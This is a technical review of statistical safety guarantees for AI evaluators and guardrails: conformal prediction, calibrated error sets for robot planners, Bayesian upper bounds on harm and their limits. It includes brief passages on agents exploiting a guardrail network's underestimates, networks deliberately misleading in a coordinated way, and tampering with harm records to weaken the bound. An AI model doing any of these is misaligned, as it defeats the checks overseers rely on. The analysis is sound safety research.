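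In one test, the model marked the pixels of a gut image that belonged to a polyp, and the loss was the share of the polyp it missed. Angelopoulos and colleagues set α to 0.1, calibrated on 1,000 images and checked the result on another 781. Over 1,000 random splits, the average loss was 0.0987, so the procedure was hardly more cautious than necessary. But random splitting makes the calibration and test images exchangeable, as the procedure assumes. The test therefore confirms that the procedure works when this assumption holds, but doesn't show how often it holds in a clinic.

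The guarantee can fail completely if the loss sometimes rises with λ. Suppose an evaluator screens each step as a program moves a company's records to a new database. A lenient evaluator lets the program finish safely, and a very strict one blocks it at the start, but one in between stops it halfway, corrupting the records. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that for some losses of this kind, the procedure's expected loss can be arbitrarily close to the maximum, whatever the target.

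They also restore the guarantee by replacing the loss at each λ with the highest loss at that λ or any stricter one, a repair that *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes too. But this can make the evaluator too cautious. In the database example, the lenient settings now count as harmful because a stricter setting would do damage, so the evaluator may block the program altogether.

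*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead splits the proof into two steps. The first shows that a loss that never rises with λ makes the procedure stable, which roughly means that leaving a case out of the calibration doesn't lead to a riskier setting for that case. The second shows that stability keeps the risk under control. This second step can apply to other losses if someone can show that the procedure is stable for them. That matters when λ controls the policy itself, as in *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), because the expected loss may then rise with λ even if the user intended it to fall.

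### Planning with calibrated errors

Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, apply conformal prediction to a robot planner that works from camera images. A neural network compresses each image into a short list of numbers, and these numbers together with their recent changes make up the state s. The world model forecasts the next state from s and the action u. Its error e is also a list of numbers, so the bound on it is a region:

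E(s, u) = { e : eᵀ Σ(s, u)⁻¹ e ≤ q }

This is the calibrated one-step error set. Σ is an estimate of how large the errors usually are in each direction, and it makes the set an ellipsoid. The expression eᵀΣ⁻¹e is the square of the scaled error from the battery example, extended to several dimensions. Conformal prediction sets q, which determines the size of the ellipsoid. As before, the coverage holds even if Σ is wrong.

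An error outside its set at any of a plan's T steps could be dangerous, so the planner allows each step a failure rate of δ/T to keep the total probability of failure below δ. For a plan of 10 steps with δ = 0.1, each set must contain its step's error with 99% probability. The planner then computes a "tube" around the plan, which contains every state the robot could reach while the errors stay within their sets. It looks for plans whose whole tube avoids the forbidden states. A separate classifier recognizes those states, using a threshold that Nath and colleagues calibrated on held-out examples of violations.

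The planner must also keep the tube inside a second ellipsoid that contains about 90% of the calibration states. The calibration data include few error measurements outside this region, so q is a poor guide to how wrong the model might be there.

The tube's guarantee depends on staying in the region. It says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the robot's true states remain inside the tube for the whole plan. The theorem assumes that the errors the robot meets are exchangeable with the calibration errors. That assumption would be very hard to defend outside the region, but staying inside doesn't prove it. The planner could stay in the region and still spend most of its time in a part that the recorded robot rarely visited, where the model is poor. Nath and colleagues acknowledge that exchangeability is an assumption, and support it by collecting calibration data from varied starting points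 and goals.

Another reason for doubt is that the main text describes the calibration data as held out, but according to an appendix they come from the same expert runs used to train the models. If the world model was trained on the transitions used for calibration, its errors on them are probably too small, and so is q.

Nath and colleagues tested the planner in simulation on three tasks, with 35 random combinations of start and goal for each. A two-jointed arm had to avoid certain angles, another arm had to move a cube without raising its gripper above 9 cm, and a pair of arms had to carry a rope over a bump. The table gives the share of runs that obeyed the constraint.

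| Task | Full method | Constraint and region, no error margins | Constraint only | No constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Cube | 94% | 31% | 25% | 0% |
| Rope | 100% | 69% | 78% | 54% |

The error margins seem to have made most of the difference. Adding the region without them helped a little with the cube, but the rope score was lower. No test used the margins without the region, so it isn't clear how much the region contributes to the full method. With the rope, the full method was safer and reached the goal almost as often, in 89% of runs compared with 92% for the two versions without margins.

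These results are good evidence that calibrated margins make a planner safer, but they don't test the theorem closely. For the rope, Nath and colleagues set the failure rate at 0.4, so the guarantee was at best 60%, far below the observed 100%. The theorem covers only a single plan of 5 or 10 steps, while recorded runs of these tasks could last around 80 or 100 steps. The planner the team tried on real robot arms had neither the constraint nor the margins.

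Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, instead calibrate the predicted probability that a robot steered by camera will stay safe over the next several frames. Some of their predictors use a world model to forecast the coming images and pass them to a safety evaluator. Over long horizons, small forecasting errors build up until the images no longer resemble those the evaluator trained on, and its risk estimates become unreliable. Mao and colleagues therefore adapt the evaluator as the robot runs, as well as calibrating its output. In their tests on two simulated systems and small physical racing cars, calibrated probabilities were easier to predict over long horizons than safe-or-unsafe verdicts.

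### A valid bound for any model

Proponents' strongest claim, as Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates state it, is that the bound's coverage guarantee holds even if the model is "an extremely poor fit to the data" and the sample is small. The proof above supports this, since it does not depend on how good the forecasts are or what distribution the outcomes follow. By contrast, the penalty that Jin and colleagues construct for large problems depends on their assumption of linearity.

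Conformal prediction directly answers Hatfield-Dodds's objection about validating the world model, because its guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate. The operator has to show only that the next case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, which is a claim about where the cases come from. For a robot that keeps running the same kinds of errand, this may be much easier to establish than the accuracy of a neural network.

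The guarantee holds even if the model's forecasts are useless. Suppose the robot's world model forecasts a charge of 0% for every errand. The score 0 − y is then the outcome with its sign reversed, and the lower bound is the 10th smallest charge among the 99 past errands. If that charge is 22%, then "at least 22%" is a valid 90% bound for the next errand. But the bound is the same for every errand, long or short, so an evaluator using it would have to approve all of them or none.

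## The case for a Bayesian upper bound on the probability of harm

Conformal prediction needs no correct model, but it requires the next case to be exchangeable with the calibration cases. Bengio and colleagues drop that requirement in their 2024 proposal for a guardrail, an evaluator that checks each action just before an agent takes it. The agent may keep meeting new kinds of situations, but the guardrail's hypotheses must include a correct description of the world. Bengio and colleagues presented the proposal at the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence.

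### From hypotheses to a bound

A hypothesis here is a full account of how observations arise, which also gives each action a probability of harm. The guardrail starts with a prior, which assigns each hypothesis a weight before any data come in. The weights add up to 1. Bayes' rule turns them into posterior weights, which take the data into account:

posterior weight ∝ prior weight × probability of the data under the hypothesis

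Suppose an agent wants to delete a folder, and no program has opened the folder in the past week. The guardrail considers three hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Prior weight | Probability of a week without use | Posterior weight | Probability of harm | Posterior weight × harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody needs the files | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 1% | 0.007 |
| A monthly report needs them | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 20% | 0.050 |
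| A live program needs them | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 90% | 0.045 |

In the first row, 0.50 × 0.84 = 0.42. The products for all three rows add up to 0.60, so the first row's posterior weight is 0.42/0.60 = 0.70.

The last column adds up to 0.102, so the average probability of harm is 10.2%. A guardrail that vetoes anything above 15% would approve the deletion if it used this average. The cautious rule instead takes the hypothesis with the highest number in the last column, the monthly report, and uses its probability of harm, 20%, as the bound. With this bound, the guardrail vetoes the deletion.

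Multiplying by the weight keeps a far-fetched hypothesis from deciding every case. But if a live program does need the files, the true probability of harm is 90% and the bound of 20% is much too low. The theorems give conditions under which this can't happen.

### Independent data

The first theorem assumes that the observations are independent draws from one distribution. It also assumes that the hypotheses are countable (they could be numbered in a list), that no two predict the same distribution of data, and that the true hypothesis is among them with a prior weight above zero. Under these assumptions, there is almost surely some number of observations after which the cautious rule never underestimates the probability of harm.

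The bound holds because the posterior weight of the true hypothesis approaches 1 as data accumulate, so it eventually exceeds the weight of every other hypothesis. The rule picks the hypothesis with the highest product of posterior weight and probability of harm. If it picks a false hypothesis after that point, that hypothesis has a lower weight than the true one but at least as high a product, so its probability of harm must be higher.

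The theorem doesn't give the number of observations needed. Bengio and colleagues note that how quickly evidence for the true hypothesis builds up depends on how much the false hypothesis's predictions differ from the true one's. For a fair coin and equal prior weights, reaching odds of 20 to 1 against a false hypothesis typically takes about 6 tosses if that hypothesis predicts 90% heads, and about 15,000 if it predicts 51%.

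### Dependent data

An agent's actions affect what it observes next, so its data are rarely independent, and the true hypothesis may never gain the most weight. The second theorem relies on a weaker guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true hypothesis's weight never drops below δ times its prior weight. If that prior weight is 0.2, there is at most a 5% chance that the weight ever drops below 0.01.

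This follows because 1 divided by the true hypothesis's weight does not rise on average from one observation to the next when the data come from that hypothesis. Bengio and colleagues compare it to the price of a share that offers no expected profit. If such a share had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its purchase price, an investor could buy it, wait to sell at that price and make money on average, which contradicts the assumption.

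The guardrail uses this fact to shortlist hypotheses. It ranks them by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a set fraction (the cut-off) of the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest probability of harm under any shortlisted hypothesis. If the cut-off is below δ times the true hypothesis's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true hypothesis stays on the shortlist at all times. While it is on the shortlist, the bound is at least the true probability of harm.

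In the folder example, a 95% guarantee that holds whichever hypothesis is true requires a cut-off below 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01. All three hypotheses are then on the shortlist, and the bound is 90%. A cut-off of 0.1 would remove the live-program hypothesis and lower the bound to 20%, but the guarantee would then be at most 50% if that hypothesis were true.

A simpler version of the theorem omits the shortlist, but its bound can be too loose to be useful. It divides the highest product of weight and harm, here 0.05, by δ times the truth's prior weight. With δ = 0.05 and a prior weight of 0.20, the upper bound on the probability of harm is 0.05/0.01 = 5, or 500%, which tells us nothing because a probability can't exceed 100%.

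The second theorem covers every moment and every action at once, so its guarantee holds however the agent chooses its actions, as with the joint bounds in pessimistic value iteration. But the guarantee requires the exact posterior, and the user has to set the cut-off without knowing which hypothesis is true or how much prior weight it has.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated bandit with 10 arms. Each arm has a random list of ten digits, each 0 or 1, which the agent can see. An arm's average reward is the number of positions where its list and a hidden list of the same kind both have a 1. Individual rewards vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1. The agent starts by giving equal probability to each of the 1,024 possible hidden lists.

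If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is roughly the average reward expected from the best arm, so the most rewarding arms are also the most dangerous. The agent favours arms with high expected rewards. It plays for at most 25 steps, and the episode ends early if the guardrail rejects every arm.

The comparison covered four guardrails over 10,000 episodes, with various limits on the acceptable probability of harm:

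| Guardrail | Explosions | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the true hypothesis | almost none at low limits, many at a limit of 10% | generally higher than with the posterior average |
| Posterior average | none at low limits, frequent at higher ones | generally lower than with the truth known |
| Shortlist, very low cut-off | few | low, because it rejects almost everything |
| Shortlist, cut-off near 1 | frequent | higher up to a point, until early explosions cut it short |
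| Highest product | similar to the shortlist with a low cut-off | similar to the shortlist with a low cut-off |

Even perfect knowledge doesn't prevent harm if the limit is too loose. An agent that takes 25 actions, each with a 10% chance of an explosion, sets off at least one in 93% of episodes.

With a middling cut-off, the shortlist performed much like the plain average, sometimes a little better and sometimes a little worse. This is disappointing for the cautious bound because the test conditions were ideal. The truth was always among the hypotheses, the computer could calculate the posterior exactly, and the definition of an explosion was clear. The theorem also offers little at such settings. Each hypothesis has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee requires a cut-off below about 0.00005, and any cut-off above about 0.001 comes with no guarantee.

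A separate test measured how often the shortlist's bound was at least as high as the true probability of harm. With larger cut-offs, this happened far more often than the theorem guarantees. But at those cut-offs the bound was usually too low for actions with a true probability of harm of 50%, and less dangerous actions accounted for the good overall figure. Marginal coverage can likewise be high overall even when the bound usually fails for dangerous actions.

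### When the truth is missing

Both theorems require the truth to be among the hypotheses. In an example from Bengio and colleagues where it isn't, a coin is fair, but the guardrail's only hypotheses are 70% heads and 30% heads, with equal prior weights. The weights then swing back and forth forever, and each hypothesis at times comes close to certainty.

Now suppose an action does harm if the next toss is heads, so the true probability of harm is 50%. A nominal 95% guarantee calls for a cut-off just under 0.025. If tails are ahead by 6 or more after 100 tosses, the 70% hypothesis is off the shortlist and the bound is 30%, below the true 50%. This happens about 31% of the time. If the truth had been among the hypotheses, the chance of the bound ever being too low would have been at most 5%.

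The 2024 paper offers a partial remedy for independent data. If the true hypothesis is missing, the posterior can still settle on the hypotheses that come closest to predicting the data. However, a hypothesis can predict past data well and still be wrong about harm. In the coin example, both hypotheses are equally close to the truth, so we learn only that the posterior weight will stay on the pair.

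Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, reply with a much larger set of hypotheses. They propose training a network to approximate the posterior, without rewarding it for the effects of its predictions. A hypothesis can be anything expressible in natural language, mathematics or computer code of any length, and shorter descriptions get more prior weight. Every known scientific model could be written this way, so they consider it reasonable to assume that the set contains a correct hypothesis.

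*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned draft posted to the forum LessWrong, objects that this assumption presupposes what the guarantee was meant to prove. To know that a hypothesis describes the world correctly wherever harm is at stake, one would have to check that the system's world model is adequate, and the bound was supposed to make that check unnecessary. (LessWrong automatically rejected the draft under a rule against text written with language models. It has no authority as a source, but the argument deserves an answer.)

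The objection is too strong for narrow problems. In the bandit, the designers knew that one of 1,024 lists was correct and relied on the data to learn which. An engineer may similarly know the equations that govern a robot arm but not the friction in its joints. Knowing that the truth is somewhere in a set is much easier than having an accurate model. But nobody can list the possibilities this way for an agent that can act almost anywhere, so there the objection seems right unless the set is as broad as the one proposed in 2026.

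### What a broad prior costs

A broad set of hypotheses leaves little prior weight for each, but data can still rule out false ones quickly. With a million equally weighted hypotheses, a 95% guarantee needs a cut-off below 0.00000005, so a false hypothesis drops off the shortlist once the data favour the truth over it by about 20 million to 1. If a coin is fair, ruling out the hypothesis that it lands heads 90% of the time typically takes only 33 tosses.

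The trouble comes from false hypotheses that agree with the truth on all the data so far. One example is the true hypothesis plus a clause saying that deleting this particular folder causes a disaster. If the clause makes the description 50 bits longer and each bit halves the prior weight, the new hypothesis has about a million-billionth of the truth's weight. No observation will lower that share until someone deletes the folder. But if the truth itself takes 1,000 bits to describe, its prior weight is about 10⁻³⁰¹, and the cut-off has to be lower still. Once the truth has most of the weight, the disaster hypothesis is therefore far above the cut-off and makes the shortlist. The guardrail then blocks the deletion, as it would almost any action nobody has tried.

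The first open problem Bengio and colleagues list is that some simple hypotheses may predict harm from harmless actions, however much data there is. They suggest having a mentor demonstrate safe behaviour.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) develops that suggestion for an agent that maximizes its average reward over all hypotheses. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's hypotheses allow for rewards as low as −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent therefore sees little to gain from trying anything new, and a possible huge loss. When the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor takes over. Mentors also take over at random moments, less and less often, so the agent can learn from them.

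Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, if L is large enough, the agent itself is never the first to cause any event that a short program can recognize. Each extra bit in that program doubles the L required. The agent learns to do about as well as its best mentor at almost all times, but it also avoids harmless new things, including achievements beyond any mentor's ability. The agent as defined can't be run because its calculations are uncomputable. The proof also relies, again, on the assumption that the truth is among the agent's hypotheses.

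### A network in place of the posterior

For realistic sets of hypotheses, nobody can compute the posterior exactly. The 2024 paper suggests training a neural network to estimate it and to help find the cautious hypothesis quickly. If the network tends to underestimate the probability of harm, the bound will be too low, and an agent may learn to exploit those errors.

One reply in the 2026 paper is to leave a margin for the network's error. If the network's estimate is within 2 percentage points of the exact posterior probability and the limit is 5%, the guardrail should approve only actions with an estimate of 3% or less. This works if someone knows the size of the error, but Bengio and colleagues leave measuring it to future work. They also accept that after any finite amount of training, the network may be overconfident on some rare questions. These questions may come up more often if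 an agent is looking for them.

Their other reply concerns networks that mislead on purpose. To bring about a disaster that takes many steps, a network would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that very few possible networks do that and that training never rewards it. Their theorem limits the probability of ending up with a dangerous network to the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous networks at any level of training error before training starts, and the second is how much training can multiply that share. If the share were one in a billion and training could multiply it by 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. They give reasons to expect both numbers to be small but report no measured values.

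This argument explicitly excludes honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, so it doesn't answer the worry about ordinary optimism. The 2026 guardrail also no longer searches for a cautious hypothesis. It estimates the posterior average and withholds an output if releasing it would raise the odds of harm too far above those of staying silent. In the folder example, the average was 10.2%, while the shortlist gave 90%. Safety therefore depends on the posterior, and Bengio and colleagues say their theorems don't establish whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards.

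### Specifying harm

The guardrail also needs a definition of harm. In the 2024 proposal, developers need a source of data about harm, but they can describe harm in ordinary language rather than as a formula. The guardrail treats different readings of the description as different hypotheses. If "don't damage user data" might cover temporary files, the bound uses that stricter reading as long as it stays on the shortlist. Turning such descriptions into quantities with reliable probabilities is still an open problem.

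A subtler difficulty is that the data include only recorded harm. Suppose one hypothesis predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when someone records it. While the records are accurate, both fit the data equally well, so the ratio of their weights stays the same, and with a low enough cut-off both are likely to stay on the shortlist. If the harm hypothesis counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can veto the first attempt to tamper. But once an attempt succeeds, the false records count as evidence for the recording hypothesis, and the harm hypothesis may drop off the shortlist.

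The 2026 paper leaves the choice of harmful event to the designers. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition able to withstand optimization pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, but argue that theirs needn't be perfect because it affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis, not the network's training. This keeps the network from learning to exploit a bad definition, but a separate agent whose proposals the guardrail screens can still look for harmful actions that the definition misses.

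## The case that a useful bound still needs an accurate world model

A conformal bound around a useless forecast is valid, but it is the same for every action. A Bayesian bound over a very broad set of hypotheses can also be valid, but an evaluator using it would reject almost any new action. A sceptic can argue from these cases that a bound that holds as often as stated is easy to get, but one narrow enough for an evaluator to approve any worthwhile action requires the same accuracy that the bound's proponents hoped to do without.

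### Where the width comes from

Suppose two world models forecast an outcome of 5 for the same action, and any outcome below 0 counts as harm. In 90% of past cases, the accurate model was off by at most 1 and the rough model by at most 8. Subtracting these margins gives lower bounds of 4 and −3. Both bounds are valid, but an evaluator would approve the action with the accurate model and veto it with the rough one. With the rough model, it can approve only actions with a forecast of 8 or more.

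Calibration can't close this gap, because it measures a model's errors without reducing them. Even a perfect model would need some margin for chance. If the accurate model is perfect, its margin of 1 is all due to chance. With normally distributed errors, chance then has a standard deviation of about 0.6, while the rough model's total errors have a standard deviation of about 4.9. If the rough model's own mistakes are independent of chance, they have a standard deviation of 4.8 and account for nearly all of its margin.

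In theory, too, the width of a conformal bound depends on the model, though its coverage doesn't. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) recounts a result showing that split conformal intervals can come close to the narrowest possible ones. That result assumes that each outcome is a fixed function of the case plus noise that is alike for all cases. It also assumes that the model becomes accurate, with its forecasts approaching this function as the training data grow.

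### Rare harm

An evaluator that guards against disasters needs a failure rate far below 10%. With n calibration cases and a failure rate of α, a conformal margin is finite only if

n ≥ 1/α − 1

To limit failures to one in 10,000, the evaluator needs at least 9,999 cases with known outcomes. With exactly that many, the margin is the largest error in the set, so a single unusual case determines it.

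Even then, one in 10,000 is the failure rate averaged over all the calibration sets the evaluator could have drawn. If the cases are independent, there is about a 14% chance that the true rate is more than twice as high. To be 95% sure that the true rate is no higher than one in 10,000, the evaluator would need about 30,000 cases.

A low failure rate also widens the gap between the two models. With normal errors, a 99.99% margin is about 2.4 times as wide as a 90% margin. The accurate model's margin grows from 1 to 2.4, which still leaves a lower bound of 2.6 for the action above. The rough model's margin grows from 8 to 19, and its lower bound drops to −14. If very large errors are more common than under a normal distribution, both margins grow faster.

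### Long horizons

If an action's consequences unfold over 100 steps, the bound can fail at any of them. The probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the failure probabilities at each step (the union bound). If each step's bound holds with 99% probability, that sum is 100 × 1% = 100%, so there is no guarantee for the whole path. The actual probability that all 100 bounds hold depends on how the failures are correlated. It is 37% if they are independent, 99% if they all occur in the same runs, and 0% if no two ever occur in the same run.

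To guarantee 95% for the whole path this way, α has to be 0.05/100 = 0.0005 at each step. This requires at least 1,999 calibration cases, and if the errors are normally distributed, the margin is about twice as wide as at 90%.

These wider margins then build up along the path. Zidan and colleagues list compounding prediction errors among the persistent challenges for world models. Suppose each step adds an error of at most m, and any earlier deviation gets multiplied by g from one step to the next. After 100 steps, the total deviation is at most

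m × (1 + g + g² + … + g⁹⁹)

If g is 1, this comes to 100m. If deviations grow by 5% at each step, as they might for a robot balancing a pole, it comes to about 2,610m, so each forecast would have to be within about 0.0004 of the truth to keep the final deviation below 1. If deviations shrink by 10% at each step, the total never reaches 10m.

### Failures hidden in an average

Marginal coverage can hide failures, as it did with the driver's weekday trips. In the worst case, the situations where a 95% bound fails are exactly the dangerous ones. Barber and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose predictions hold for 95% of patients overall but for none under 25.

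Requiring conditional coverage of 95% in every situation can't solve this without assumptions about the world. Barber and colleagues restate a theorem from work by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman. If a method guarantees 95% coverage in almost every situation, whatever the distribution of the data, then its intervals have infinite expected width in almost every situation. The only exceptions are situations that have a positive probability of recurring exactly.

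Data can't rule out a surprise at a point nobody has observed. A situation described by continuous measurements, such as a speed and a temperature, will practically never recur exactly. A second world could be identical to the real one except that the outcome is minus one million within a tiny region around this situation. If the region is small enough, data from the two worlds will almost always look the same, so the method will return the same interval in both. In the second world, that interval has to include minus one million 95% of the time, so it must do so almost as often in the real world. The same argument works for minus one billion or any other number, so the interval's average width can't be finite.

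*Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) describes how statisticians have since looked for guarantees between marginal and conditional coverage. Barber and colleagues asked for 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of all cases. One way to get this is to require 99.5% coverage overall. Failures then make up at most 0.5% of all cases, so even if they all occur in one such group, they are at most 5% of it.

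This crude method is nearly the best available. Their main theorem implies that, for continuous measurements, any method with this guarantee returns intervals that are on average at least 95% as wide as the narrowest intervals with 99.5% overall coverage. Protecting groups as small as 0.1% of cases requires 99.995% overall coverage, which takes at least 19,999 calibration cases.

Barber and colleagues call the resulting intervals extremely wide, but the width depends on how the errors are distributed. If the errors are normally distributed with the same spread in every case, raising coverage from 95% to 99.5% widens the interval by only 43%. The interval widens much more if a few errors are enormous, which is the case that matters for preventing disasters.

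Bounding a typical outcome instead of a single one may not make the evaluator's task easier. *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) proves that, without assumptions, bounding the median outcome in a given situation (the value that the outcome exceeds half the time) is fundamentally as difficult as predicting the outcome itself. The pessimistic learner with two arms avoided this problem because it had repeated trials of exactly the same arm.

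These theorems rule out a guarantee, but a bound can still do well in practice. If the evaluator scales each margin by a good estimate of the error for that kind of case, coverage may be close to 95% everywhere. However, this requires an accurate model of where the world model goes wrong, and a sceptic would count that as another accurate model that the evaluator needs.

### Who knows what really happened?

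Checking calibration means comparing forecasts with outcomes, so someone has to know the outcomes. If a treatment takes five years to show its effects, the newest forecasts that can be checked are five years old. Some outcomes can never be observed, including what a vetoed action would have done.

People often have to record failures by hand. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) describes a robot that serves fried eggs from a spatula. In 900 recorded runs, people marked the frames where the egg had fallen or flipped over, and the robot's evaluator learned from these labels what counts as failure.

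Nath and colleagues had an easier task, because their simulator could label each image by a known rule. But calibrating their classifier for forbidden states to a 1% rate of missed violations requires at least 99 recorded violations. A simulator can produce these at no risk, but nobody wants to create such a record of serious harm in the real world.

When the outcome is hard to judge, as with the quality of legal advice, the "true" outcomes in the calibration set may be the verdicts of a fallible judge. Suppose the bound fails in one case in 10,000 according to the judge, but the judge overlooks a failure in one case in 1,000. The true failure rate could then be as high as 11 in 10,000. The judge therefore has to be more reliable than the guarantee, and if the judge is another AI evaluator that predicts consequences, the same question arises about its accuracy.

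### When a rough model is enough

An evaluator using the rough model, with its margin of 8, can still approve an action with a forecast of 20. A model can be less accurate when the action is further from danger.

The evaluator will also veto many harmless actions, but a veto does little harm if there is a safe default, such as leaving a delivery robot on its charger or passing a payment to a human clerk. Suppose each harmless action is worth 1 and a disaster means a loss of 1,000. An evaluator that vetoes 80 out of 100 harmless actions loses 80, less than a tenth of the loss from one disaster. This argument fails when doing nothing is also dangerous. A car halfway through overtaking a lorry has no safe default, so the evaluator needs a bound for braking as well as for accelerating.

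For long horizons, the evaluator can calibrate on whole runs rather than single steps. Seo and Bajcsy score each recorded run by its largest error and set the margin from these scores. If the runs are exchangeable, the margin holds at every step of a new run with the stated probability, without a union bound. A 95% guarantee requires at least 19 complete runs. At 100 steps per run, that is 1,900 steps, barely fewer than the 1,999 single steps above.

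Setting the margin for whole runs makes the exchangeability assumption easier to defend, since successive errors within a run are related but separate runs may well be exchangeable. The margin can also be narrower. If all the large errors occur in 4% of runs, a 95% margin for whole runs can leave those runs out, given enough data, whereas a margin that may fail at only 0.05% of steps has to cover nearly all the large errors.

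Whole-path calibration makes rare harm harder to bound, because each run counts as only one case. On the real robot, Seo and Bajcsy calibrated with 50 runs, which is too few to guarantee a failure rate below 1 in 51, or about 2%. To guarantee a rate of 1 in 10,000, they would need 9,999 runs.

Feedback helps with errors that build up. Nath and colleagues' planner computes corrections along with the plan, so the robot steers back when it drifts. In the example above, corrections that turn 5% growth per step into 10% shrinkage would reduce the total deviation from 2,610m to less than 10m. The planner still needs a model of how its actions move the robot, but it doesn't need to forecast each error.

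Conditional coverage also becomes possible for groups chosen in advance. An evaluator could calibrate separately for night and day driving if it has enough cases of each. If the groups overlap, Barber and colleagues compute a margin for every group that contains the new case and use the largest. They show that these margins are close to the best of this kind if the collection of groups is simple enough for the amount of data.

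A natural collection contains every group of similar cases, meaning those within some distance of a chosen point. Its complexity is the number of measurements per case plus one. For a slightly stronger version of the guarantee, Barber and colleagues prove that no method improves on the crude one when n cases have at least 2n + 1 measurements each. A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels contains 49,152 numbers, so the result would apply to raw images with up to 24,575 cases. Nath and colleagues' world models avoid this obstacle in the tasks with constraints by compressing each state into 10 or 24 numbers. But similarity then depends on those numbers. If they leave out the oil on a spatula, the evaluator will group slippery and dry spatulas together, and the bound may fail on every slippery one.

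All of these replies depend on some knowledge of the world, such as what the safe default is or which groups matter. That knowledge is often far less than an accurate model, so the sceptic's claim is too strong for familiar tasks with room for error. The claim is much harder to answer for rare harms, or for valuable actions that come close to the threshold.

### Calibrating the worst case

Seo and Bajcsy measured how much calibration helps an evaluator that assumes the worst. Their method, LUCID, uses a world model that compresses camera images into a state and predicts a probability distribution over the next state. A second network then searches for the most harmful alternative prediction that meets two conditions:

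1. It must stay within a set distance of the model's own prediction. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution departs from another.
2. It must rarely lead to states that a separate detector considers unlike the training data.

Conformal prediction on whole runs sets both the distance and the detector's threshold. The evaluator lets the robot act as planned if the robot could still avoid failure under the worst remaining prediction. Otherwise a fallback controller takes over.

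The first test used a simulated car that had to avoid a circular area while its steering reversed at random or random pushes moved it off course. Seo and Bajcsy knew the rules of this world, so they could compute which states were truly unsafe. They calibrated on 1,000 runs with a failure rate of 1% for each condition. In the table, false alarms are the share of safe states that the evaluator classified as unsafe, and missed dangers are the share of unsafe states that it classified as safe.

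| Version | False alarms, reversed steering | Missed dangers, reversed steering | False alarms, pushes | Missed dangers, pushes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUCID | 3.7% | 4.6% | 2.3% | 6.6% |
| Half the calibrated distance | 1.1% | 13.6% | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Twice the calibrated distance | 12.6% | 2.2% | 73.3% | 0.7% |
| Calibrated, without the detector | 38.1% | 0.1% | 75.9% | 0.0% |
| Calibrated, with ordinary straight-line distance | 79.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 25.0% |

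Calibration reduced excess pessimism. With pushes, doubling the distance raised false alarms from 2.3% to 73.3%, and halving it made the evaluator miss over a quarter of the unsafe states. Calibration found a good distance between these two without access to the true answers.

However, the last two versions also used calibrated thresholds, and they did badly. With reversed steering, straight-line distance produced false alarms in 79% of safe states, while LUCID did so in under 4%. They differed in how well the measure of distance matched the way the system moves. Calibration alone didn't make the evaluator useful, which is good evidence for the sceptic's main point.

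In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to tilt one block so that another slid off it onto a third, with the sliding block's weight and friction varying from run to run. Seo and Bajcsy ran each version 2,000 times. With one of the task controllers, the results were:

| Evaluator | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 54% |
| Uses the model's ordinary predictions | 45% | 54% |
| LUCID | 73% | 19% |
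| LUCID without the detector | 0% | 43% |

The version without the detector never completed the task and still failed in 43% of runs, probably because the fallback controller can't identify the least bad option when every option is predicted to be disastrous. Vetoes can therefore make a system less safe, as well as less useful, if the fallback relies on the same world model.

Seo and Bajcsy also repeated the test with fixed weight and friction, so that the remaining uncertainty came from the model's errors and its limited view. With the same kind of controller, LUCID succeeded in 81% of runs, compared with 60% for the evaluator that used ordinary predictions and 43% with no evaluator. Calibrated caution therefore seems to help with gaps in the model's knowledge as well as with random variation in the task. On the real robot with the eggs, LUCID cut the failure rate from 44% to 13%.

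In each test, the world model had trained on hundreds or thousands of runs of the same task. Seo and Bajcsy acknowledge that the search for a worst case can't find outcomes the model never learned to represent. If no egg ever stuck to the spatula in the training data, the worst case probably won't include a stuck egg. They also warn that the coverage is only marginal, meaning it holds on average rather than in every case, and that it may weaken as the search pushes the predicted states away from the calibration data.

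## Whether coverage survives a new policy fixed in advance

Suppose the delivery robot's operator calibrated a 90% battery bound when 20% of errands were hilly, and the bound fails on half of the hilly errands and none of the flat ones. A new dispatch policy then makes 60% of errands hilly. Hills drain the battery as they did before, but the bound now fails on 30% of errands, so coverage drops to 70%. It can't drop further in this case, because no kind of errand has become more than three times as common, so the failure rate can at most triple from its original 10%.

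The operator wrote the new policy without looking at the calibration errands, so the shift is easier to correct than if the operator had used those errands to choose the policy. If the operator knows how much more or less common each kind of errand has become, the old records are enough to restore coverage.

### Weighting the old cases

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) weights each calibration case by its density ratio. Here the ratio is 0.6/0.2 = 3 for a hilly errand and 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for a flat one.

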